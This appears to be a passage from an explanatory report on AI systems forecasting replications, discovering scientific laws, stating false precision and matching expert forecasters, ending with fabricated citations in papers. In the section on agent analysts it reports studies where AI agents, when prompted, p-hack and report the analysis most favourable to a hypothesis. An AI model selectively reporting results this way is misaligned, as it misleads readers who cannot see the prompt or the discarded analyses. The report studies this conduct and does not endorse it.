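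This is why the contest organisers chose claims with undisclosed results, and why the contest's low scores deserve more weight than higher ones from tests on old projects. SCORE's results have been public since April 2026, so the training data of later models may include them. Some slightly older models could still be tested fairly. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), a paper on AI agents that rerun published analyses, gives August 2025 as the training cutoff for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Without web access, those two should have no access to SCORE's published results, although their training data might include individual replications that came out earlier.

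### A test that would settle the question

A decisive test would have several named language models, without web access, forecast replications that are still under way. Experts, laypeople and a formula that uses only the original statistics would forecast the same claims. With about 300 claims, slightly more than SCORE replicated, an accuracy of 75% would have a margin of error of about 5 points, compared with 14 points for SCORE's human forecasts. The replications would need large samples, because van Aert and colleagues found that a single replication of ordinary size can settle little. If a real but small effect has a 60% chance of reaching significance in the replication, even the best possible forecast for that claim has an expected Brier score of 0.24.

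Each model would make its forecasts twice, once from the bare claim and once from the full paper. If models beat laypeople on the bare claims, their forecasts would be drawing on more than plausibility, as the optimists expect. They would have to beat the formula when given the full papers to show that they can also weigh evidence. The sceptics would be right if the models did neither, especially if they kept giving high probabilities to appealing claims that failed to replicate.

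Nobody has announced such a test, but The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament* comes close. Its organisers plan to open it in December 2026 with $500,000 in prizes. Entrants will receive the registered plans of randomised social science trials that have not yet reported results, and must submit a probability forecast for each outcome by March 2027. The organisers will drop any trial whose results come out before that deadline and score the rest as they report during 2027. One of the two divisions requires teams to submit a package that regenerates their forecasts, so outsiders should be able to see which winning methods rely on language models. Because the trials are new studies rather than retests of published claims, the tournament will not directly test whether a model can identify which published findings are wrong.

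## Can AI find a true law in data and reject a false one?

When AI systems forecast a replication or the outcome of an experiment, they judge a claim that somebody has already made. They now also propose regularities of their own by analysing data and suggesting hypotheses, and these are harder to check. A computer can verify a new mathematical proof step by step, but a formula that fits all the data so far may still be false.

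### How equation discovery works

Equation discovery, also called symbolic regression, is the search for a formula that describes a set of measurements. A typical program works like this:

1. It builds many candidate formulas from a short list of operations, such as addition, multiplication and the sine function.
2. It adjusts the constants in each candidate to fit the data as closely as possible.
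3. It penalises long formulas, because a formula with enough terms can fit anything, including measurement errors.
4. It alters and recombines the best candidates and repeats the process.
5. Researchers test the winner on held-out data, which the program never used.

A language model can take over the first step and suggest formulas that make sense for the subject.

The last step is weaker than it sounds if the held-out data come from the same range as the rest. Suppose researchers measure a treatment's benefit at doses from 1 to 4 and compare three formulas.

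| Dose (x) | √x | 1 + ½ log₂ x | 3x ÷ (x + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.79 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 4.32 | 2.94 |

With ordinary measurement error, more data on doses between 1 and 4 would hardly help distinguish these formulas, yet at a dose of 100 their predictions range from about 3 to 10. The third formula implies that the benefit can never exceed 3, so a researcher who happened to choose it could announce a ceiling even though a formula without one fits the data just as well. A penalty on complexity would favour √x, but the shortest formula need not be the true one. Only measurements at higher doses would show which formula is right.

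### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Kepler could predict where planets would go from the shape of their orbits, decades before Newton explained the orbits with a law of force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits also picks up Newton's law:

force = constant × mass A × mass B ÷ distance²

Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in systems it had not seen. Using a planet's last position as the prediction for its next one also does well on this measure, but the transformer's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller.

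The researchers then gave the network extra training on examples of the force acting on planets, and ran a symbolic regression on its force predictions. The regression produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × mass A)), which leaves out both the distance and the other mass. The same regression found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities.

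The formulas differed between samples, which suggests that the network didn't apply a single law, since a single law should have yielded the same formula each time. The strangeness of any one formula is weaker evidence, because symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of poor predictions, whether or not the network calculated forces that way.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text covers gravity at length. For each solar system, they gave the models the planet's positions and 10 of 450 force values, without identifying the values as forces. Most of the models' estimates of the other values were poor.

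*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the transformer's failure to the way it received positions. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate labels, so the network had to learn which labels stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, added noise during training to stop errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network could use. Its internal activity almost perfectly encoded the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse, as in Kepler's account, when it could use 100 positions, and the gravitational force when it could use two.

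The network with 100 positions made better long-range predictions but represented force less accurately, so predictive accuracy alone can't show which law a network has learned. Liu and colleagues also knew in advance that Newton's equation needs only two positions. Someone looking for an unknown law would not know which restriction to impose.

### Current scores on law discovery

A model can pass a test of law discovery by remembering the formula, so newer benchmarks are designed to make memory less useful. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes two of them. LLM-SRBench uses equation problems meant to reduce memorisation, and NewtonBench has 324 tasks in which researchers have altered known laws from 12 areas of physics. For example, gravity might weaken with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. The model chooses its own experiments and then submits a formula.

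The main score on NewtonBench is symbolic accuracy, the share of tasks in which the submitted formula matches the hidden law. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) defines a match without regard to the values of fitted constants, so a high score is little evidence that a model gets those values right.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores of a plain agent with those of an agent that records its hypotheses, the evidence for and against each, and its current confidence in them. The hardest tasks combine a difficult law with a complex system around it.

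| Model | All tasks, plain | All tasks, with record | Hardest tasks, plain | Hardest tasks, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 60.9% | 3.7% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 53.0% | 7.4% | 17.6% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 66.5% | 72.1% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

None of these models is among the strongest current ones, so the scores don't show the best that AI can do. In 25% of the runs that Yu and colleagues analysed, the plain agent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made claims that its own data did not support, and in 16% it kept a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it. Keeping a record lowered these rates to 20% and just under 10%.

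*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 118 problems from current research. In one test, models received real data and tried to beat the best published formula. A score of 50 means a tie with that formula, and the best of the fourteen models, GPT-6, scored 51. In the other test, the researchers changed the structure of a published formula, for example by adding a term, and hid the result in a simulator that the models could query. GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden law in 42% of problems, and the models averaged about 13%.

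Remembering a published formula helped models recover only the familiar part of a law. On problems where every model could write down the published formula without seeing data, the models recovered that formula's structure in 92% of cases, compared with 61% where none could. They found the complete hidden law at nearly the same rate in both groups of problems. In a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how materials absorb light, all fourteen models recovered the published form, but none found the full altered law.

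Huang and colleagues also checked the formulas for real data against scientific requirements from the literature, such as physical constraints. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more scientifically valid in 53.6% of comparisons (counting ties in validity as half), compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the difference in fit was large, the figure rose only to 66%. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

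The hidden-law tasks also always contain a law to find, so their scores don't measure how often a model would report a law in data that contain only noise.

### How training data affect discovery

A model's training text contains neither the laws that nobody has found yet nor the falsehoods that the model could make up. In their theorem on fabrication, Kalai and Vempala assume that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true, which would give a model almost no way to tell an undiscovered law from a made-up one.

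Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, relaxed this assumption. They describe a frontier of unseen statements that existing evidence makes credible but doesn't settle. If each of these has a probability between α and β of being true, then for the statements a model generates from the frontier:

α ÷ (1 − α) ≤ expected discoveries ÷ expected falsehoods ≤ β ÷ (1 − β)

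If each candidate had a 10% to 25% chance of being true, a model would produce three to nine falsehoods for every discovery, on average. A developer could improve the ratio by limiting the model to candidates that are more likely to be true, but the discoveries would then be less surprising.

Kalai and Vempala prove that the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data sets a minimum rate of fabrication for a calibrated model. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that the same share also limits how much such a model can discover.

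Their experiments support the link. They trained open-weight models on datasets in which different shares of the facts appeared only once, then asked the models for chemical formulas of materials with certain properties, or for changes to DNA sequences that would produce certain patterns of gene regulation. They counted an answer as a discovery if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more such facts consistently led to more discoveries, and differences in the diversity of the data did not explain this. The link weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. The discoveries were individual materials and sequences, so the experiments don't show that the same holds for general laws.

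The ratio describes a model's output before anyone tests it. Testing can remove most of the false claims if the test is good, but a poor test may appear to confirm them.

### A test that confirmed a false pattern

Linguists test whether language models can recognise grammatical constructions, which are patterns with their own form and meaning, such as the passive. If a model reliably separates one construction from another, that can look like evidence that the distinction is real. *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know* (Dunn and Eida, 2025) examined what happens when the distinction is not real.

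Researchers collected 100 sentences for each of five grammatical constructions and showed GPT-4 six at a time, all of the same construction. The prompt gave an invented name, such as the "Alternate Application construction", with one example, and asked for the three sentences that matched. There was no correct answer because all six sentences shared a construction, but GPT-4's groupings were 90% to 95% consistent across different examples, whichever name the prompt used. A linguist who had proposed such a construction would have taken this consistency as confirmation that it existed.

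The percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Each appears to rest on 100 prompts, with six sentences per prompt drawn at random from a set of 100. Most pairs of sentences that appeared together would have done so only once, and GPT-4 can't treat a pair inconsistently unless it sees the pair at least twice. The pooled prompts provide better evidence. When Dunn and Eida divided each construction's sentences into two groups based on GPT-4's choices, 71% to 81% of sentences had only ever been paired with others from their own group. They could find no grammatical difference between the groups.

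A second experiment used the internal representations of Pythia 1.4b, a small open model. One algorithm split the sentences of each construction into two clusters, and a second learned to tell the clusters apart. The second algorithm scored 0.93 to 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.79 to 0.93 for real constructions. A high score was almost guaranteed, because the first algorithm had created the boundary that the second learned. The same mistake is harder to spot when researchers notice a pattern in a model's output and then use that model to test whether the pattern is real.

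Both models are old, but a simple safeguard works for any model. Researchers can run the same test on a hypothesis they know is false. If the false hypothesis also passes, the test is not evidence for the hypothesis they care about.

### The same data, different conclusions

AI agents can also reach opposite conclusions from ordinary data. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents three datasets, each with a hypothesis to test and a quantity to estimate. One hypothesis was that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Another was that AI assistance slows programmers down.

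Four models ran the analyses under five personas. In the prompt, the models were told that the hypothesis was implausible, given no opinion on it, told that it was plausible, asked for analyses that would support it, or openly encouraged to p-hack, that is, to try analyses until one gave the desired result. From the first persona to the last, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

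Most of the shift came from instructions to find support, and calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made little difference by comparison. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that models will follow such instructions, and weaker evidence about any bias of their own. Such compliance is still a serious problem for readers, who rarely see the prompt behind an analysis.

An AI auditor checked all 4,946 runs and rejected 23% of those with a neutral prompt and 57% of those with the p-hacking persona. The audit narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it, because agents can reach different conclusions through individually defensible choices.

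*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) identifies two ways a persona affects the result. Over ten rounds, agents with opposing personas tried increasingly different analyses. They then reported an analysis that suited their persona better than the average analysis they had tried. The result can therefore be biased even if every reported number is correct.

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that two AI agents given the same task and data could reach different conclusions, even without personas. Human analysts disagree too, as SCORE's reanalyses showed, but organising dozens of them takes months. With AI agents, one person can easily produce hundreds of analyses and publish only the most convenient. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the full range of results instead, and disclosing the exact prompts. The full range would show readers how much a claimed effect depends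 on the analyst's choices.

### Choosing among ideas

A system that generates many candidate laws also has to pick the good ones. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini often found better formulas than it submitted. Its best candidate scored an average of 14 points higher than its final answer on a 100-point scale for fit, while the gap was 3 or 4 points for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. When GPT-5.4-mini chose among five of its own final laws, 60% of the time another candidate was better on fit or validity and at least as good on the other measure.

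A related skill is judging whether a study could test an idea. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and removed the results. They asked 12 models whether each proposal was methodologically sound, first with a standard prompt and then with a strict prompt to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong.

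| Prompt | Unsound proposals rejected | Sound proposals accepted | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26% | 92% | 59% |
| Strict | 80% | 36% | 58% |

With the standard prompt, the models approved 74% of the unsound proposals. The strict prompt cut this to 20% but also made them reject most of the sound ones. The models were poor at telling sound proposals from unsound ones under both prompts, and the strict prompt did not help. A model that approved everything would average 50% accuracy. GPT-5.4 did best with the standard prompt, at about 70%, but rejected every proposal under the strict one.

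The labels came from conference reviewers, who had seen the full papers and may have judged the methods partly by the results. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers assess 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound, so the labels are unlikely to explain most of the problem.

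The largest source of expert opinion on hypotheses in other sciences is a survey of 6,749 scientists. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, extracted the central puzzle from each, and had 26 models propose hypotheses to explain it. The scientists who wrote each preprint then rated five of these hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. After quality checks, 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists remained.

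Scientists rated social science hypotheses lowest for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, although the differences between fields were small. These ratings are opinions about untested ideas. Scientists gave higher probabilities to hypotheses that resembled their own, so a low rating may partly reflect unfamiliarity.

Human authors proposed null hypotheses, which predict that an effect is absent, in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so much less often. In 91% of the cases where the human authors had proposed one, no model did. Bao and colleagues suggest that models inherit this tendency from a literature that favours positive results, though they did not test that explanation directly. A system that hardly ever proposes null hypotheses is poorly suited to finding out which claimed regularities are false.

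Models also rated the hypotheses leniently. Their ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly, and no model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any of the measures. A fairly small model trained on the scientists' preferences agreed with them better than the leading AI judges did, but it learned what scientists find promising, which may differ from what is true.

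### Data with no law in them

To measure whether models can reject false laws, testers would have to include datasets that contain no law. Some datasets would come from a simulator with a hidden law, as in NewtonBench. Others would contain only noise, or a smooth slope where a well-known claim predicts a threshold. Models could answer that they had found no law. If they proposed a formula, they would have to commit to it before the testers checked it on data from outside the original range. Each model would analyse every dataset twice, once with a neutral prompt and once when asked to find support for a particular claim.

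A model's false alarm rate may matter more than its discovery rate. Suppose a model finds 42% of real laws, as GPT-6 did in the simulator, and also reports a law in 30% of the datasets that have none. (The 30% is invented, because existing benchmarks don't measure this rate.) If half of 1,000 datasets contain a law, the model will report 210 true laws and 150 false ones, so 58% of the laws it reports will be true. If only one dataset in ten contains a law, it will report 42 true laws and 270 false ones, so 13% will be true.

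The optimists would be right if strong models rarely reported a law in data that contain none, whatever the prompt, and if their formulas still worked outside the range of the original data. Frequent false alarms would support the sceptics, especially if the models favoured formulas that resembled famous claims. For regularities about societies, testing with a simulator could only be the first stage. The second stage would need data from countries or years that nobody has yet analysed, and researchers would register the model's formula, its constants and the range where it should apply before anyone collected those data.

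## Invented precision in numbers and forecasts

Benchmarks for finding laws often give full credit for a formula with the right form, even if its constants have the wrong values. People who ask a chatbot about societies usually want those values, and a model can give them to any number of decimal places.

### What a digit claims

Suppose a chatbot states that 37.4% of people talk to their plants. Read literally, the last digit means that the true share lies between 37.35% and 37.45%, since any other value would round differently. A random survey can support that claim at 95% confidence only if it has enough respondents:

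respondents = 1.96² × share × (1 − share) ÷ margin²

Estimating a share of 37.4% to within 0.05 percentage points takes a survey of about 3.6 million people. A survey of 1,000 has a margin of about 3 points either way, so it could support "somewhere between 34% and 40%".

| Stated share | Margin, read literally | Respondents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, to the nearest ten | 5 points | 370 |
| 37% | 0.5 points | 36,000 |
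| 37.4% | 0.05 points | 3.6 million |

Each extra digit of precision in a survey estimate requires a sample about 100 times larger. The formula behind this covers only random sampling error. Adding respondents won't remove the error caused by a leading question or by plant lovers being more likely to answer the survey.

If 374 of 1,000 respondents give a certain answer, a pollster can accurately report 37.4% for that sample. Applying that figure to the whole population without mentioning the sample is falsely precise. So is quoting Dunbar's number as 150 without the range around it.

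### Whether stated ranges contain the truth

A model can avoid false precision by giving a range, but the range has to be wide enough. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested models' ranges on estimation questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The correct answers were powers of ten, so a range only had to include the right order of magnitude. Ranges that were supposed to contain the answer 99% of the time contained it about 65% of the time.

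Asking for more certainty hardly helped. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, along with ranges the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer before choosing one.

| Certainty requested | Stated ranges containing the answer | Calculated ranges containing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The model's internal probabilities evidently reflected more uncertainty than its stated ranges. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model reasons as if only some of the possibilities were available to it. If those possibilities held 65% of the total probability, even a range meant to always contain the truth would contain it only 65% of the time. This explanation fits the flat results, but it is an assumption that the researchers did not check by looking inside a model.

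They corrected the model's ranges using 500 questions with known answers. They measured how far each true answer fell outside the model's range, then widened the ranges for new questions by enough to cover the desired share of answers. The widened ranges contained the answer about as often as they should. A user could correct GPT-4's inflated effect sizes in simulated experiments similarly. But the method needs many similar questions with known answers, and nobody has these for, say, the rates at which governments fall. It also guarantees the right share only on average, so the range for any one constant could still be badly wrong.

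The models in this estimation test were small and cheap. Most of the newer models in Vivalt's study of economics trials gave ranges of about the right width. But the effects in that study were mostly close together, while the answers in the estimation test spanned many orders of magnitude. On SciPredict's questions about natural-science experiments, models' confidence ratings were almost uninformative. A model's ranges may therefore be reliable on one kind of question and far too narrow on another.

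### How a false regularity enters a forecast

Forecasters can't look up numbers about the future, so they have to estimate them. A common method has three steps, shown here with made-up figures for the chance that a government will fall within a year of a mass protest.

1. The base rate is how often the event happened in comparable past cases. If 5 of 50 such governments fell, the base rate is 10%.
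2. The trend is how that rate has been changing. If 3 of the latest 20 governments fell, the forecaster might move to 15%.
3. The adjustment allows for whatever is unusual about the case. Suppose the army has split, and past splits were twice as common before governments fell as before they survived. That doubles the odds from 15:85 to 30:85, which is a probability of 26%.

If a model instead starts from a rate of 40% that no source contains, the same adjustment turns odds of 40:60 into 80:60, or 57%. The rest of the reasoning is sound, and the outcome won't expose the mistake, because 57% looks like a good forecast if the government falls. If 26% was the right probability, the invented rate adds about 0.10 to the expected Brier score, but detecting that difference would take many such forecasts.

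Models are probably prone to inventing base rates for narrow categories, because these rates resemble the rarely stated facts that models tend to get wrong. Even a real base rate depends on which cases count as comparable, and a model can choose those cases badly without making anything up.

Automated forecasters work in roughly this way. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for AI systems, says the bot that won in the second quarter of 2025 searched the web, wrote one report on historical rates and another on the particular situation, then combined five forecasts from several models. Searching for a rate is safer than recalling one, but it can also turn up a popular false figure. Because the final number came from five separate lines of reasoning, no single explanation accounts for it.

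A supposed historical cycle can distort the second step. If recessions occur at random, once a decade on average, the chance of one next year is the same however long ago the last one was. A forecaster who believes in a ten-year cycle will think a country nine years past its last recession is due for another.

Random events look regular surprisingly often. If four events happen at random, the three gaps between them will all fall within 30% of their average about 6% of the time. Someone who checks ten unrelated kinds of event has a 46% chance of finding at least one such "cycle". A model trained on text about many historical series can draw on many of these accidental cycles.

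Doubling times, by contrast, are tempting because some fit past data very well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take on software tasks that the model completes half the time. These horizons have doubled at a fairly steady pace. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, varied how the analysis handles uncertainty about the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

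The two results are compatible because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 raises the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The doubling time would change only if the error grew or shrank as tasks got longer, as could happen if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler had no data to test that.

A constant doubling time in AI time horizons is weaker evidence of a law than it appears, because equal proportional increases in task length do not always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

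Language models seem to forecast worse when they write a story about the future, which is a concern for people who use them to draft scenarios. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) asked 12 models for probabilities directly, and then asked them to write a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the question on the day of the outcome. Eleven of the 12 did worse with the script. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3, which did best on direct questions, worsened from 0.135 to 0.199. Lu also told the models that the two forecasters are never wrong, which may explain part of the decline. The models are now old, and Lu scored only the final probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether the scripts relied on invented history.

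### The race with expert forecasters

The best AI forecasting systems now do about as well as the best people on short-term questions. In Metaculus's tournaments, a team of the ten strongest bots competes with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest scores, where zero means that the two teams did equally well and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

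| Tournament | Bot team's score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The change since mid-2025 is far too large to be luck, but the small improvement from spring to summer 2026 could easily be chance. The team result overstates how well AI forecasters do in general. All 274 bots together scored −12.1, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A person who asks an ordinary chatbot for a forecast shouldn't expect top-ten performance.

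ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in past forecasting tournaments. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions, half from prediction markets and half generated from regularly updated data such as inflation rates and riot counts. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked highest, and the group also included models from xAI and Google DeepMind.

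"Indistinguishable" means that the data can't separate the two, which is weaker than showing they are equal. The comparison is also indirect. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The benchmark's team had acknowledged in 2025 that its leading model had answered none of the superforecasters' questions, and that the comparison relied entirely on other models that had answered some of each set.

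Metaculus provides better evidence on this point because its bots and professionals answer the same questions at about the same time. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, also changed his mind. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot led that summer's Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots, and that bots held three of the top five places.

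The institute had predicted parity by extrapolating a linear trend. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that the best model scored 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters, and that the leading scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. The projected date for parity was November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The announcement came four months before the projected date, well inside the interval.

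The extrapolation worked, but the month was less exact than it looked. The same post projected parity in March 2026 for market questions and June 2026 for the others, both earlier than the overall date, perhaps because different models led on each kind. Lu's extrapolation from other questions put parity some time before May 2027. The line also can't continue for long, since it would reach a perfect score of zero around 2031.

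### What a good forecasting score shows

Forecasting tournaments score a model's probabilities but not the reasoning behind them, and some models do well with little reasoning. ForecastBench gave models the current market price for some questions, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. Its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Its accuracy on these questions therefore came from the traders, whatever history it might have cited to support its forecasts.

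Beating the market price is much harder. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the leaderboard in August, found that 442 entrants had scored worse than the market price they were given. After allowing for the number of entrants tested, no entrant had reliably beaten it. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. Matching superforecasters on these questions therefore depends partly on not making the given price less accurate.

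A forecaster can also get a good Brier score because most of the questions have the same answer. In Metaculus's tournament in the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "No". Metaculus prompted its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo, which is good advice for such questions and can be followed without knowing any historical law.

Short deadlines also make false regularities harder to detect. The questions in Lu's study resolved after an average of 38 days. Over that time, a forecaster who believes a quantity doubles every 7 months expects growth of about 13%, and one who believes it doubles every 12 months expects about 7%. Both would give nearly the same answer to many yes-or-no questions, so a good record on questions about next month is weak evidence for either doubling time. Over five years, the first forecaster expects the quantity to grow 380-fold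 and the second expects 32-fold.

The exception is a question that depends on the regularity itself, such as whether a quantity will cross a certain level by a given date. Bots used to be weak on questions that asked for a number. In the 2025 tournament, the bot team trailed the professionals by 23 points on those questions and by 15 on yes-or-no questions, although the comparison included only 21 numeric questions.

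Another problem with tests on past events is that a model's training data may include the outcomes. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) gave 15 models 254 prediction-market questions and no web access. Large commercial models appeared 35.8% better than small downloadable ones. On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, the advantage was only 8.9%.

Memorised answers probably explain much of the drop, though perhaps not all of it. Any model without access to news will struggle to forecast events well after its training data ends, and that alone could bring the scores closer together. But contamination still makes any judgement of the models' reasoning unreliable, because a model that has memorised the outcome can cite almost any base rate or cycle and still appear to have forecast well.

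To test whether the models did worse only because traders had fresher news, Douven also compared them with market prices from the date each model's training data ended. Those prices were still considerably more accurate. In tournaments with live questions, which avoid the contamination problem, the best systems often arrive at sensible probabilities. Finding out whether they also cite true regularities would require checking each cited rate and trend against the historical record.

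### A trend that changed pace

Even a trend that closely fits carefully measured data can stop holding. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports how well its models predict text after pretraining. The measure is called loss or log-perplexity, and lower is better. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative logarithm. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. The loss is the average of these values over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a test text. OpenAI's test text was code that the models had not trained on.

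In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models released since 2022. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Over ten months, loss would fall by about 0.02 at the old rate and 0.13 at the new one, raising the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next token by about 2% and 14% respectively. A forecast made at the end of 2025 by extending the first line would have been based on more than three years of data, but would have been badly wrong within months.

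The slow period may not have reflected a law of AI progress. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous comment on METR's analysis, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the first trend line reflected one company's difficulties, and the second may reflect a period of catching up that will also end. This is a guess, based partly on outside estimates of OpenAI's training schedule, but it shows why a good fit is not enough for a forecast without some reason to think that whatever produced the trend will continue.

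There is also some doubt about the shape of the curve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break. He adds that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though later training made the models far more capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's loss curve, likewise notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

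Whether AI progress has changed pace depends on what a forecaster measures. Epoch AI, a research group, looked for an earlier acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared and found none on one of its four metrics, where a single straight line fitted best. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Swedish news site, two broad indexes of AI capability show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss, and the speed-up in Anthropic's loss is less clear.

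Techkoll also reports that METR now says OpenAI's loss is falling four to ten times as fast as before, depending on how the lines are fitted. The figure of 7.1 is a correct result of one calculation on 13 models, but a chatbot that repeated it without the range would be giving a decimal place that the data cannot support.

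## Do people believe and pass on fabricated findings?

A false number in a chatbot's answer does little harm until somebody believes or repeats it. Most conversations with chatbots are private, so the best evidence that people pass on fabrications comes from scientific papers that cite nonexistent works.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from four collections. Three of them hold preprints, which authors post before peer review: arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles. The count worked like this:

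1. Software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in two large databases of academic work. It found 95.1% of the titles.
2. A language model removed references to non-academic sources, and the software tried the rest again after extracting the titles more carefully. That left 1.54% unmatched.
3. The researchers looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar. They accepted a title if it clearly matched a record or if several papers cited it.
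4. They subtracted the share of references that already went unmatched before chatbots became popular. The excess is their estimate of fabricated references.

The subtraction matters because real references also go unmatched, such as some to obscure journals. It also means the study estimates how many references are fabricated but doesn't identify which ones.

The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. These are the estimates for August 2025.

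| Collection | Fabricated share of references | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate a total of 146,932 for the whole of 2025, assuming that the trend continued after August. Because of that assumption, the estimate is not precise enough to justify the last few digits and is better reported as "about 150,000".

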